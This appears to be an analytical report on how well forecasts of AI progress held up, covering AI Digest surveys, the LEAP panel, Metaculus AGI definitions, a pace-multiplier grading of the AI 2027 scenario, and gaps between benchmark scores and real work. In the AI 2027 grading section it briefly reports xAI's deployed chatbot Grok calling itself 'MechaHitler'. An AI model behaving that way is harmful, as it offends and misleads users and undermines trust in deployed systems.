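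Small differences in wording can change what an answer means. For one LEAP question, the institute asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later pick each of several scenarios as the best match for reality. It then reported these shares as the scenarios' probabilities. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out that the two are different, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the report.

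Some forecasts are also conditional. In a pilot with the institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up, and what the effects on society would be, if certain hypothetical results occurred. Their answers can show why people disagree, since two people may expect different test results but agree on what would follow from them. Nobody can grade such an answer unless the condition comes true.

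### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Epoch AI found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The respondents were much more worried about AI than most people and expected much faster progress.

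Two of the benchmarks are new here. OSWorld tests AI agents on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, and FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. All questions were optional, and respondents could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of being right. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained the outcome.

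| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
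| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect, partly because two groups of forecasters made errors that happened to offset each other. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported a score of around 25%, when the previous best was 2%. The organisers listed the score as 24%, their best guess after allowing for what o3 cost to run. That was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The median among those who answered later was about 10% too high.

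On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents wrote that the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model good at breaking into computers would attract scrutiny. The organisers had given everyone a starting figure of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents made their forecasts by adding points to the starting figure, that 10-point gap accounts for half of the miss.

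The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. Respondents argued that reasoning models suited the tasks, that companies trained hard for this test, and that scores usually rise fast in the middle of the S-curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and finds the shortfall puzzling. It doubts that faulty problems caused it, citing estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's later audit found faults in about 16%, so they may explain more of the shortfall than Epoch AI assumed.

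The forecast's accuracy also depends on which reported score is used. The organisers accepted only one attempt per problem, so they excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3 with five attempts. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*, Stanford's annual report says scores on the same benchmark rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. By Stanford's figure, the forecast of 88% would have been too low.

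The OSWorld outcome changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI first published its analysis. OSWorld's developers had also revised most of the tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test from the one used to determine the outcome.

The revenue forecast was 0.93 doublings too low, an error that can be split between an outdated starting figure and underestimated growth. Respondents saw a starting figure of $4.7 billion for all three companies, but OpenAI's share of it came from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion, which is higher by log₂(6.4/4.7), or 0.45 doublings. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold, and it grew about 4.8-fold, which accounts for the other 0.48 doublings. The outdated figure may therefore explain almost half of the error, if respondents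 multiplied it by an expected growth rate. Many of their written reasons suggest they did, usually with growth of two to three times a year.

Epoch AI also considered whether people had confused annualised revenue with the year's total. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the total, so the confusion was probably a minor problem.

The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk shows how much a forecaster's score can depend on who grades the forecast. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved because OpenAI had changed how it rated this risk, but it was later resolved as a yes. Many respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training, and they put the chance of a higher rating at 30%. Without this question, the median forecaster's average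 Brier score on the risk ratings would have improved from just under 0.26 to about 0.14.

The forecasters' ranges for benchmark scores contained the outcome about as often as they should have, but their ranges for revenue were too narrow. They did better when they could extend a long series of published scores than when they had to guess how fast customers would buy.

### Did people who expected human-level AI early do better?

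On the five benchmark questions, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Their mean scores were −0.014 and +0.059, respectively, where higher is better. The gap is tiny compared with the leaderboard's range of about −6 to 2, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time if the two groups were equally good.

Staff at the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, did well individually. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Kokotajlo answered before o3, and ranked 8th among the 138 people who did so. The three beat most others on Cybench and on public concern, which they expected to rise less. They made their largest errors by expecting too much progress, Vollmer on SWE-bench Verified and the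 other two on RE-Bench. These results cover only the staff who chose to put their names to their forecasts. Lifland stayed anonymous because he was in charge of deciding the outcomes.

Respondents who expected human-level AI later predicted the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner. This is a reason not to treat the benchmark results as support for the respondents' median date of 2030 for human-level AI. The AI Futures Project notes that, because respondents were about right on benchmarks, the results "would naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for that date. Someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away, because the tests leave out most of what a job involves. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has publicly argued for long timelines. A year of benchmark scores can't show whether he or Lifland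 is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey for 2026, with questions on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. The survey closed on 25 January 2026, and its questions run to the end of the year. Two of the questions have matching markets on Manifold, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* and one on METR's doubling time. The medians below come from the markets' odds in March, assuming that the probability is spread evenly within each range.

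| Question for 2026 | Median of the market's odds, March 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR doubling time | just under 4 months | about 3.6 months by METR's November update; not yet resolved |
| Highest Epoch Capabilities Index score | about 172 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index; not yet resolved |

Faisal's figure of 3.6 months falls in the range of 3.5 to 4 months, which traders gave a 17% chance. They gave almost the same chance to each of the neighbouring ranges, and to anything below three months. For the other question, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the two models at the top of the index.

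METR's 3.6 months doesn't settle the first question, because the survey has its own method for calculating doubling time. For each model that sets a record, the organisers fit a line through all the record-setters of the preceding 12 months. This confused several traders. One expected a horizon of 19 to 24 hours by the end of the year and, after miscalculating a logarithm, asked whether that meant a doubling time below three months. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 19 hours takes about two doublings, so over a year the doubling time would be about six months. The fitted line could give a different answer if most of the rise came late in the year. A market price can therefore partly reflect how well traders understand the rules.

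For TH2, a new task suite counts only if it is a clear successor and its tasks are about as hard as the old ones of the same length. The organisers can also reject a result if the agent's computing power cost more than paying a person to do the same task. Lifland has the final say on both, and the question bears on his own published forecasts. That is no reason to expect him to be unfair, but it would help if he explained the decision in detail.

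Questions about numbers are still easier to settle than descriptions of what AI will be able to do. Cotra had also made ten forecasts about AI's abilities for 2026, and she scored them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), five months before the end of the year. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved a run of theorems, she decided that this forecast had clearly failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

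### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP panellists forecast METR's 80% horizon for the end of the year. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

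The experts' median forecast implied a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, or one doubling every seven months. That is about the pace METR had found for 2019 to 2025. At the four-month pace of more recent models, the forecast would have been about 6.4 hours. Much like Cotra in January, the panel gave most of the weight to the longer trend.

The final value could still be close to the forecasts. METR's work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original suite was 10.7 times its 80% horizon, and the same ratio would give Astra an 80% horizon of about 3.7 hours. If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was near METR's lower bound of 16 hours, its ratio was about five, and that ratio would put Astra's 80% horizon closer to eight hours. The panel's medians were therefore probably too low, but how far is uncertain, and the question has not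 yet resolved.

The panellists also forecast when agents would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. If the horizon doubled every seven months from then, it would reach eight hours in about September 2027. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

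An earlier round of forecasts, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, proved wrong sooner. In that survey, from late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so each counted for almost seven percentage points and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The improvement was therefore smaller than a comparison of the best scores suggests, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

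The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks, and its older data show the same pattern. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) describes the institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters deliberated in four stages over four months. They underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Brier scores for these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible, so both groups were confidently wrong even after months of discussion.

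AI Digest's respondents were self-selected and mostly junior, but they forecast benchmark results much more accurately than these carefully chosen panels did. They were forecasting one year ahead rather than three, which is easier, and they already expected fast progress in a period when progress was fast. In a slow year, the same self-selection would have made their forecasts less accurate.

Survey respondents can also overestimate AI's effects. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents to a 2025 business survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. AI Digest's respondents likewise expected about three times as much public concern as there was. People seem to have underestimated AI's scores and revenue, while expecting the rest of society to react sooner than it did.

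### How a definition moves the date by decades

LEAP's median expert puts artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050. In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. These forecasts refer to very different things, so they don't contradict each other.

Metaculus's weak version of AGI is a single system that can pass a conversation test, do well on a language-comprehension test and school-level mathematics, and learn an old video game. LEAP's AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. A system could meet Metaculus's definition years before it met LEAP's.

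The 2050 date is also conditional on most LEAP panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, to which the median expert gives an 80% chance. If they do, the experts put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% at around 2057, when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5/0.8). A headline that drops the condition therefore makes the experts sound about seven years more optimistic than they are.

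Metaculus also has a stricter question, for which the forecast in July was October 2032. That is 18 years earlier than the LEAP experts' date, even though the Metaculus question requires the system to assemble a complicated model car, a physical task that LEAP's definition leaves out. Much of the gap may exist because LEAP's definition requires the system to outperform humans in every office job. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who follow AI closely enough to answer this one may expect faster progress.

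The Metaculus dates for AGI have moved later as well as earlier. In December 2024, by Todd's account, its forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and 50% by 2031. *Situational Awareness*, a two-year scorecard of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay of the same name, lists those dates as 2029 and 2033 in February 2026. Both dates had moved two years later in 14 months, while AI Digest's respondents found benchmarks rising about as fast as they expected or faster. By July the 50% date had moved slightly earlier again.

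Researchers can separate the effect of wording from the effect of who answers by asking different groups the same questions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* with economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks allows the same comparison, and the forecast date varied by nine years depending on the group.

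Wording can matter even more. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was an even chance by 2047. It asked others when every occupation would become fully automatable, and for that the even-chance date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first, but the forecast date for it was 69 years later.

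## Grading a detailed scenario such as AI 2027

A survey question usually concerns one number or one milestone. A scenario links many of them in a single dated story, so anyone can check it against events before the last date arrives. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, the blogger Scott Alexander and two colleagues, follows OpenBrain, an invented company that stands for whichever American firm leads in AI. OpenBrain uses each model, starting with Agent-1, to speed up work on the next. In the story, AI is better than people at every task by the end of 2027.

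These are some of the predictions that a reader can check against a number:

| Date in the scenario | Prediction |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | The leading company is worth $500 billion |
| Mid-2025 | Agents score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified |
| End of 2025 | The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion, and its rivals are 3 to 9 months behind |
| Early 2026 | AI makes the company's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast |
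| End of 2026 | The speed-up is 1.9, annualised revenue is $55 billion and the company is worth $2.5 trillion |
| January 2027 | AI can triple the speed of algorithmic progress |

Algorithmic progress means better training methods, as opposed to more chips. A speed-up of 1.5 means the company achieves in one week what would take a week and a half without AI. Both durations include time waiting for experiments.

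### The pace multiplier

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they compared how long it took to reach a given value in the scenario with how long it took in reality. The ratio is the pace multiplier:

m = (t_scenario − t₀)/(t_real − t₀)

Here t₀ is April 2025, when the scenario came out. A multiplier of 1 means that reality is on schedule, and 0.5 means that everything takes twice as long. They averaged the multipliers within categories such as computing power, then averaged the categories, and used the result to rescale the dates still to come:

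new date = t₀ + (scenario date − t₀)/m

For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion in April 2025. The leading company in the scenario reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI took six months, reaching it in October, so the multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

The authors' own figure was 0.44. Rounding to whole months could explain the whole difference. June is 59 to 88 days after publication on 3 April, and October is 181 to 211 days after, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.49. A private company's official value also changes only when investors agree on a new price, so a grader working in September 2025 would have found no progress at all. By spring 2026, Lifland thought valuations were about on trend with the scenario, which had predicted $1 trillion for April 2026. That was true of prices in private share trading, but OpenAI's last official value was $852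 billion.

### The grade for 2025

Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that reality had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Different ways of averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%.

| Quantity | Scenario | Reality | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | well below 1 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | slightly above 1 |
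| Leading company's value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon | two versions of the path | – | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Research speed-up from AI | – | – | 0.17 |

*AI 2027* predicted a 13-point rise on SWE-bench Verified from a starting score of 72%, so a score of 74.5% covered only 2.5 of those points. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review from that October, is much more favorable. It counts scores from running many attempts in parallel and picking the best, which put Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% in late September. Its author concluded that the scenario was late by weeks rather than months.

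A commenter objected that parallel attempts might cost more than paying a person to do the work. Even if those attempts count, the commenter added, the score had risen 12 points in six months, a third slower than the scenario's 15 points in five months. The same data can also be described as a one-month delay, but only five months had passed, so that delay already means about 0.8 times the scenario's pace. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the stricter single-attempt score was still only 80.9% at the end of the year.

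The OSWorld forecast is harder to grade because the benchmark was revised in July 2025. Sonnet 4.5 scored about 61% on the new version, and another agent reached 70% in early October by making ten attempts per task. The revision raised one older model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%, so scores on one version can't simply be converted into scores on the other.

METR's 80% horizon has two grades because the forecast's public graph contained an error. The 2025 forecasting model produced many possible paths, and one grade uses a central path from among those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The real horizon kept pace with that path, with a multiplier of 1.04. The public graph mistakenly showed a faster rise, and the multiplier against that line is 0.66. The 0.66 is fairer for judging the forecast as it was presented to the public, since readers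 saw and argued about the faulty line. The corrected path is the right comparison for checking whether the real world looks like one in which that coder arrives in March 2027.

The 0.17 for research speed-up is low more because AI 2027 started from too high a value than because growth was slow. In April 2025, METR's trial, which found that AI slowed developers down, had not yet come out, and AI 2027 overestimated how much AI was already helping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario expected a rise from 1.2 to 1.4 by December and the true rise was from 1.0 to 1.2. The gain is the same, but the multiplier is zero because the true value has only just reached the scenario's starting value. The AI Futures Project said on its blog that its own grade was arguably too harsh for this reason.

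A late start also distorts the multiplier in later grades. After nine months, a multiplier of 0.17 corresponds to a delay of about seven and a half months. If that delay stayed the same, the multiplier would rise to 0.64 by the end of 2026 without any change in speed. A rising multiplier can therefore mean either that progress has sped up or that an old delay has become a smaller share of the elapsed time.

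Computing power was mostly on pace, except possibly for the size of the largest training run. In the scenario, the leading company's latest public model in late 2025 takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train, fifty times as many as GPT-4. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, a model released before the scenario was. They were extremely unsure, because companies keep these numbers secret.

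Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the overall score depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. With equal weight for every prediction, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The median is higher because it ignores how far the worst predictions fell short. If the seven computing predictions averaged 100%, the other eight must have averaged about 53% to give that mean. Averaging by category would give the seven together the weight of a single category. If there were five equally weighted categories and the other four averaged 53%, the overall score would be 62%.

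Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because they care more about what a given amount of computing power achieves than about the amount itself. This is sensible, and the choice lowered their grade. But a reader who cared mainly about data centres could use the same spreadsheet to defend a figure of 75% or more.

### What pace the authors expected

Most of the AI 2027 authors expected events to move more slowly than in their scenario, so a grade of 65% is a smaller miss than it sounds. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, when AI research by AI takes off, had already moved to 2028. He suggested treating the scenario as a fast outcome, at about the 80th percentile. Moving the explosion from mid-2027 to mid-2028 stretches 27 months to 39, which is about 0.69 times the scenario's pace and very close to the grade. Lifland's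 median of 2030 for a superhuman coder implied a much slower pace, so on this measure 2025 went faster than he had expected.

The authors chose 2027 because it was their modal (single most likely) year. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* pointed out a problem with writing a story this way. Suppose three steps must happen in sequence, and each has a 60% chance of taking four months and a 40% chance of taking twelve. A story that gives every step its most likely length ends after 12 months, but the chance of that is only 0.6³, or about 22%. The most likely total is 20 months. Steps can run late by much more than they can run early, so a story built from the most likely steps tends to finish too soon. Lifland replied that the authors had chosen 2027 from their overall forecasts for the superhuman coder, and had written the scenario partly by intuition rather than by always taking the most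 likely next step.

### Descriptions that could have failed

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace, but many of them were nearly certain to come true. The scenario said the world would get its first glimpse of AI agents, but OpenAI's computer-using agent, Operator, was already available. It also said companies would train models to follow a written specification, which the graders admit was already true at publication. Phrases such as "sometimes saving hours or even days" and "many companies" are so vague that almost any outcome would fit them.

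The prediction about personal assistants was riskier. AI 2027 predicted that companies would advertise agents for jobs such as ordering food but few people would use them, while specialised coding agents would make more of a difference out of public view. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with a demonstration of booking a trip, and it had trouble attracting users. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $500 million in annualised revenue by September. The prediction deserves credit because people could have taken to assistants first. AI 2027 also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through the chat programs Slack or Teams, which mostly didn't happen.

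The most specific claims about late 2025 did worse. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the graders put the real lead at 0 to 2 months. A reader asked which company the graders meant, since nobody can check either figure without a name. AI 2027 also predicted that no deployed model would misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless a user prompted it to. Then xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had caused only part of this behaviour, and the graders listed it as a possible counterexample.

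Another reader noticed that a graph had shown Agent-1 with an 80% horizon of between a week and a month. No model was close to that at the end of 2025, yet the graders had marked many of the statements about Agent-1 as roughly correct. The objection is a good one, because a description such as "great at helping with AI research" can be true of a much weaker model than the authors had in mind.

The scenario's 2026 chapters also had mixed results. In August the authors were pleased with the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation". In the next chapter, the Chinese government merges its AI companies' research. The authors considered this more of a miss because they had seen no sign of it happening. They thought the scenario's gap of about six months between the best American and Chinese models was about right.

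### The values for the end of 2026

The remaining predictions for 2026 fall due this month. In late September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The estimate of GPT-6 Astra's 80% time horizon is still rough.

| Quantity | *AI 2027*, end of 2026 | Latest figure |
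|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up from AI | 1.9 | about 1.7 at Anthropic |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $55 billion | near $70 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's value | $2.5 trillion | about $1.4 trillion, still under negotiation (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon | about three work weeks | roughly 4 to 8 hours (GPT-6 Astra) |

The two figures in the first row measure different things. The scenario's 1.9 is the speed-up in algorithmic progress alone, which the authors took to be about half of all AI progress, with more computing power supplying the rest. If AI speeds up only that half, overall progress goes (1 + 1.9)/2, or 1.45, times as fast. The 1.7 that the authors derived from METR's study at Anthropic is the speed-up in overall progress, and would correspond to an algorithmic speed-up of 2.4. This may be why they described it as five months ahead of the scenario.

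Revenue is also easy to confuse, because the scenario gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue over all of 2026 as well as the annual rate of $55 billion at the end of the year. The two are consistent, since revenue that grows steadily from an annual rate of $18 billion to $55 billion adds up to about $33 billion over the year. The target for the company's value isn't entirely settled either. The February grade gives $2.5 trillion, but Lifland later read the scenario as having $3 trillion for December.

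The time horizon is four to five doublings behind the scenario, further than any other measure, although it had the best grade a year earlier. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 27 minutes at the end of 2025. Reaching three work weeks (120 hours) within a year would have taken eight doublings, or one every month and a half. The multiplier of 1.04 therefore meant that progress had matched the early part of a curve that was about to become far steeper than any trend METR had measured. Matching the newer forecasting model would have required even faster growth, because at the scenario's speed it reaches a time horizon of about a year of work by the end of 2026.

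The AI Futures Project published its second grade on 16 August. It put the pace of progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's, depending on the choice of metrics and how they are averaged, and used 75% as a single figure. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace until December and averaged 75% by mid-August, it must have run at nearly 90% in between. That would be a marked speed-up, but the two grades don't cover the same predictions. The August grade dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it graded public and internal research speed-up separately. Dropping old predictions keeps a grade current, but it also removed SWE-bench Verified, one of the worst misses, so some of the improvement may come from the change in what was graded.

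### Grading one's own forecast

Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the metrics, interpreted their own wording and decided what counted as the actual outcome. They also have an obvious interest in a good result. Their grading was fairer than this might suggest. They published their spreadsheet, used a stricter SWE-bench score than a sympathetic outsider did, and gave themselves 0.17 on research speed-up although they had a decent argument for a higher score. But in August, after public concern about AI had turned out to be their largest error, they wondered whether they should have measured it differently. They may be right that their survey question is a poor measure, but forecasters rarely question a measure when it shows they were right.

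Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. FutureSearch (2026), whose forecasters had studied the models behind AI 2027 before publication and expected superhuman coders to take longer, found a year later that many specific predictions were alarmingly close to reality. In April 2026, the independent *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) rated 27 of 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed (14), ahead (3) or on track (10). It rated only 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Excluding the last two groups raises the share to 27 of 31 (87%), so the result depends mostly on how the unclear cases are counted.

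The tracker's author thinks most capability predictions are coming true late, while risk predictions are coming true early. The main example of an early one is Claude Mythos Preview, which by Anthropic's account found thousands of previously unknown security flaws on its own. The author matches this to Agent-2 in early 2027, and so counts it as about a year early. The evidence for this pattern relies heavily on that one model.

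Two-year reviews of Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay show that graders without a pace multiplier can't work out a new date from their verdicts. One scorecard rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It marks as wrong the prediction that open-source AI would fade, because freely available models were only about three to six months behind the best private ones. A commenter replied that they were much further behind, and the scorecard's author agreed that the verdict depended partly on how one reads "fade". He had also written down in advance what would change each verdict, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't do.

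In *How did Leo do* (2026), Jamie Harris called revenue the clearest miss in Aschenbrenner's essay. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous count in March was $60 billion. Harris softened the wording after a reader commented that being off by less than a factor of two was not so bad, especially as it was not yet April. Reuters, citing a source, later put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July, and OpenAI's was reportedly above $40 billion by mid-August. If the prediction meant AI companies' combined revenue, it came true a few weeks late.

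### Carrying the pace into later years

In the scenario, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then used the AI Futures Model to account for slower growth in training computing power and staff. This moved the dates later by up to about a year, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

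The result is also sensitive to the multiplier. In August the authors calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%. Someone could defend either pace with their data.

The formula gives a date for superintelligence for any multiplier above zero. It cannot represent a trend that levels off or an ability that agents never acquire. It assumes that events are following the scenario's path and that only their speed is in doubt. The predictions for 2025 and 2026 do little to test that assumption, because AI 2027 based them largely on straight-line trends. From 2027 the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and for that period it allows for events up to five times slower or faster. One sceptic, commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027*, expected much the same events as the scenario until the start of 2027. On that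 view, a good grade for 2025 and 2026 is no reason to believe the predictions for 2027.

Good early grades would be more impressive if a competing forecast had done worse. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that its author knew of no other forecasts of the same benchmark scores from the same time, and a commenter doubted that even a committed sceptic would have missed the mid-2025 values by much more. Comparison with a slower scenario that gave equally specific numbers would have been a much better test.

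The first prediction that separates the two views is nearly due. The scenario has Agent-2 tripling the speed of algorithmic progress in January 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would happen in August 2027. If AI is still only doubling that speed by then, it would make more sense to doubt the predicted acceleration than to lower the 75% estimate and move the dates again.

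## Checking test results against real work

Most of the measurements behind these forecasts come from test tasks, which leave out much of what makes real work hard. Most of these omissions make a forecast too optimistic, though some make it too pessimistic. During 2026, METR, OpenAI and Google published enough data on real work to allow a rough comparison with test results.

### What the test tasks leave out

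METR's suite consists of tasks that a program can score. Agents probably do better on such tasks than on work in general, so a forecast based on the suite will be too high for other work. Faulty scoring can instead make agents look less capable than they are, as it did on SWE-bench Verified.

The instructions for a test task specify what the agent should deliver. Lee points out that at work it isn't always clear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about the quality of the result. A forecast based on test results is therefore again too high, except for jobs already specified in detail.

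Test agents also work alone. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR says that its tasks would probably be harder if agents had to coordinate or compete with other agents, which is another reason to expect worse results at work. But colleagues at work can also answer an agent's questions about a request or correct it halfway through, and a test that allows neither may underestimate how well the agent would do.

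A mistake can do more damage in real work than in a test. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives an example. In October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, and the next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. In a benchmark, the model would have failed one task because of such an error. Forecasts that ignore the damage to later work will be too high.

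Real projects also have a long history of decisions and unwritten habits. The contractors in METR's test are as new to a task as the agent is, so the test doesn't measure how much worse an agent does because it doesn't know that history. This also makes the forecast too high for work that insiders do.

The size of the bias depends on the kind of work. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks where a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. OpenAI found that the price attached to each software task in the SWE-Lancer test didn't correlate with a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of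 work involved. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, doesn't know why there was no correlation.

Kwa also says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. This could make progress look faster than it is across all work, because the suite includes few tasks that nobody expects agents to manage soon.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough to merge

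In March 2026 METR reported that open-source maintainers, who decide which changes to merge into a project's official version, would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects had reviewed 296 changes written by agents.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this, so strict or inconsistent reviewing doesn't explain the result.

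If half of the passing changes aren't good enough to merge, Claude Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified becomes about 40%. This conversion is rough, because the study covered agents from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write tidier code. The benchmark also has faulty tests, so some of the changes that failed may have been good enough.

The finding also affects forecasts of trends. Even if the accepted share stays at half, a rise of 20 points on the benchmark adds only 10 points of usable code. A forecaster who treats the benchmark score as the share of usable code would therefore overestimate the annual gain in points as well as the level.

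METR warns against treating the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. The 40% is an estimate of how much of their code a project could accept unchanged, and the share might be considerably higher after one round of comments and revisions.

### What OpenAI and Google published about their own work

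OpenAI's September post covers tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks and grouped them by the estimated time a human would need. Unlike METR, it did not time people doing the same tasks. It also counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which may favour work that is easy to check, as benchmarks do.

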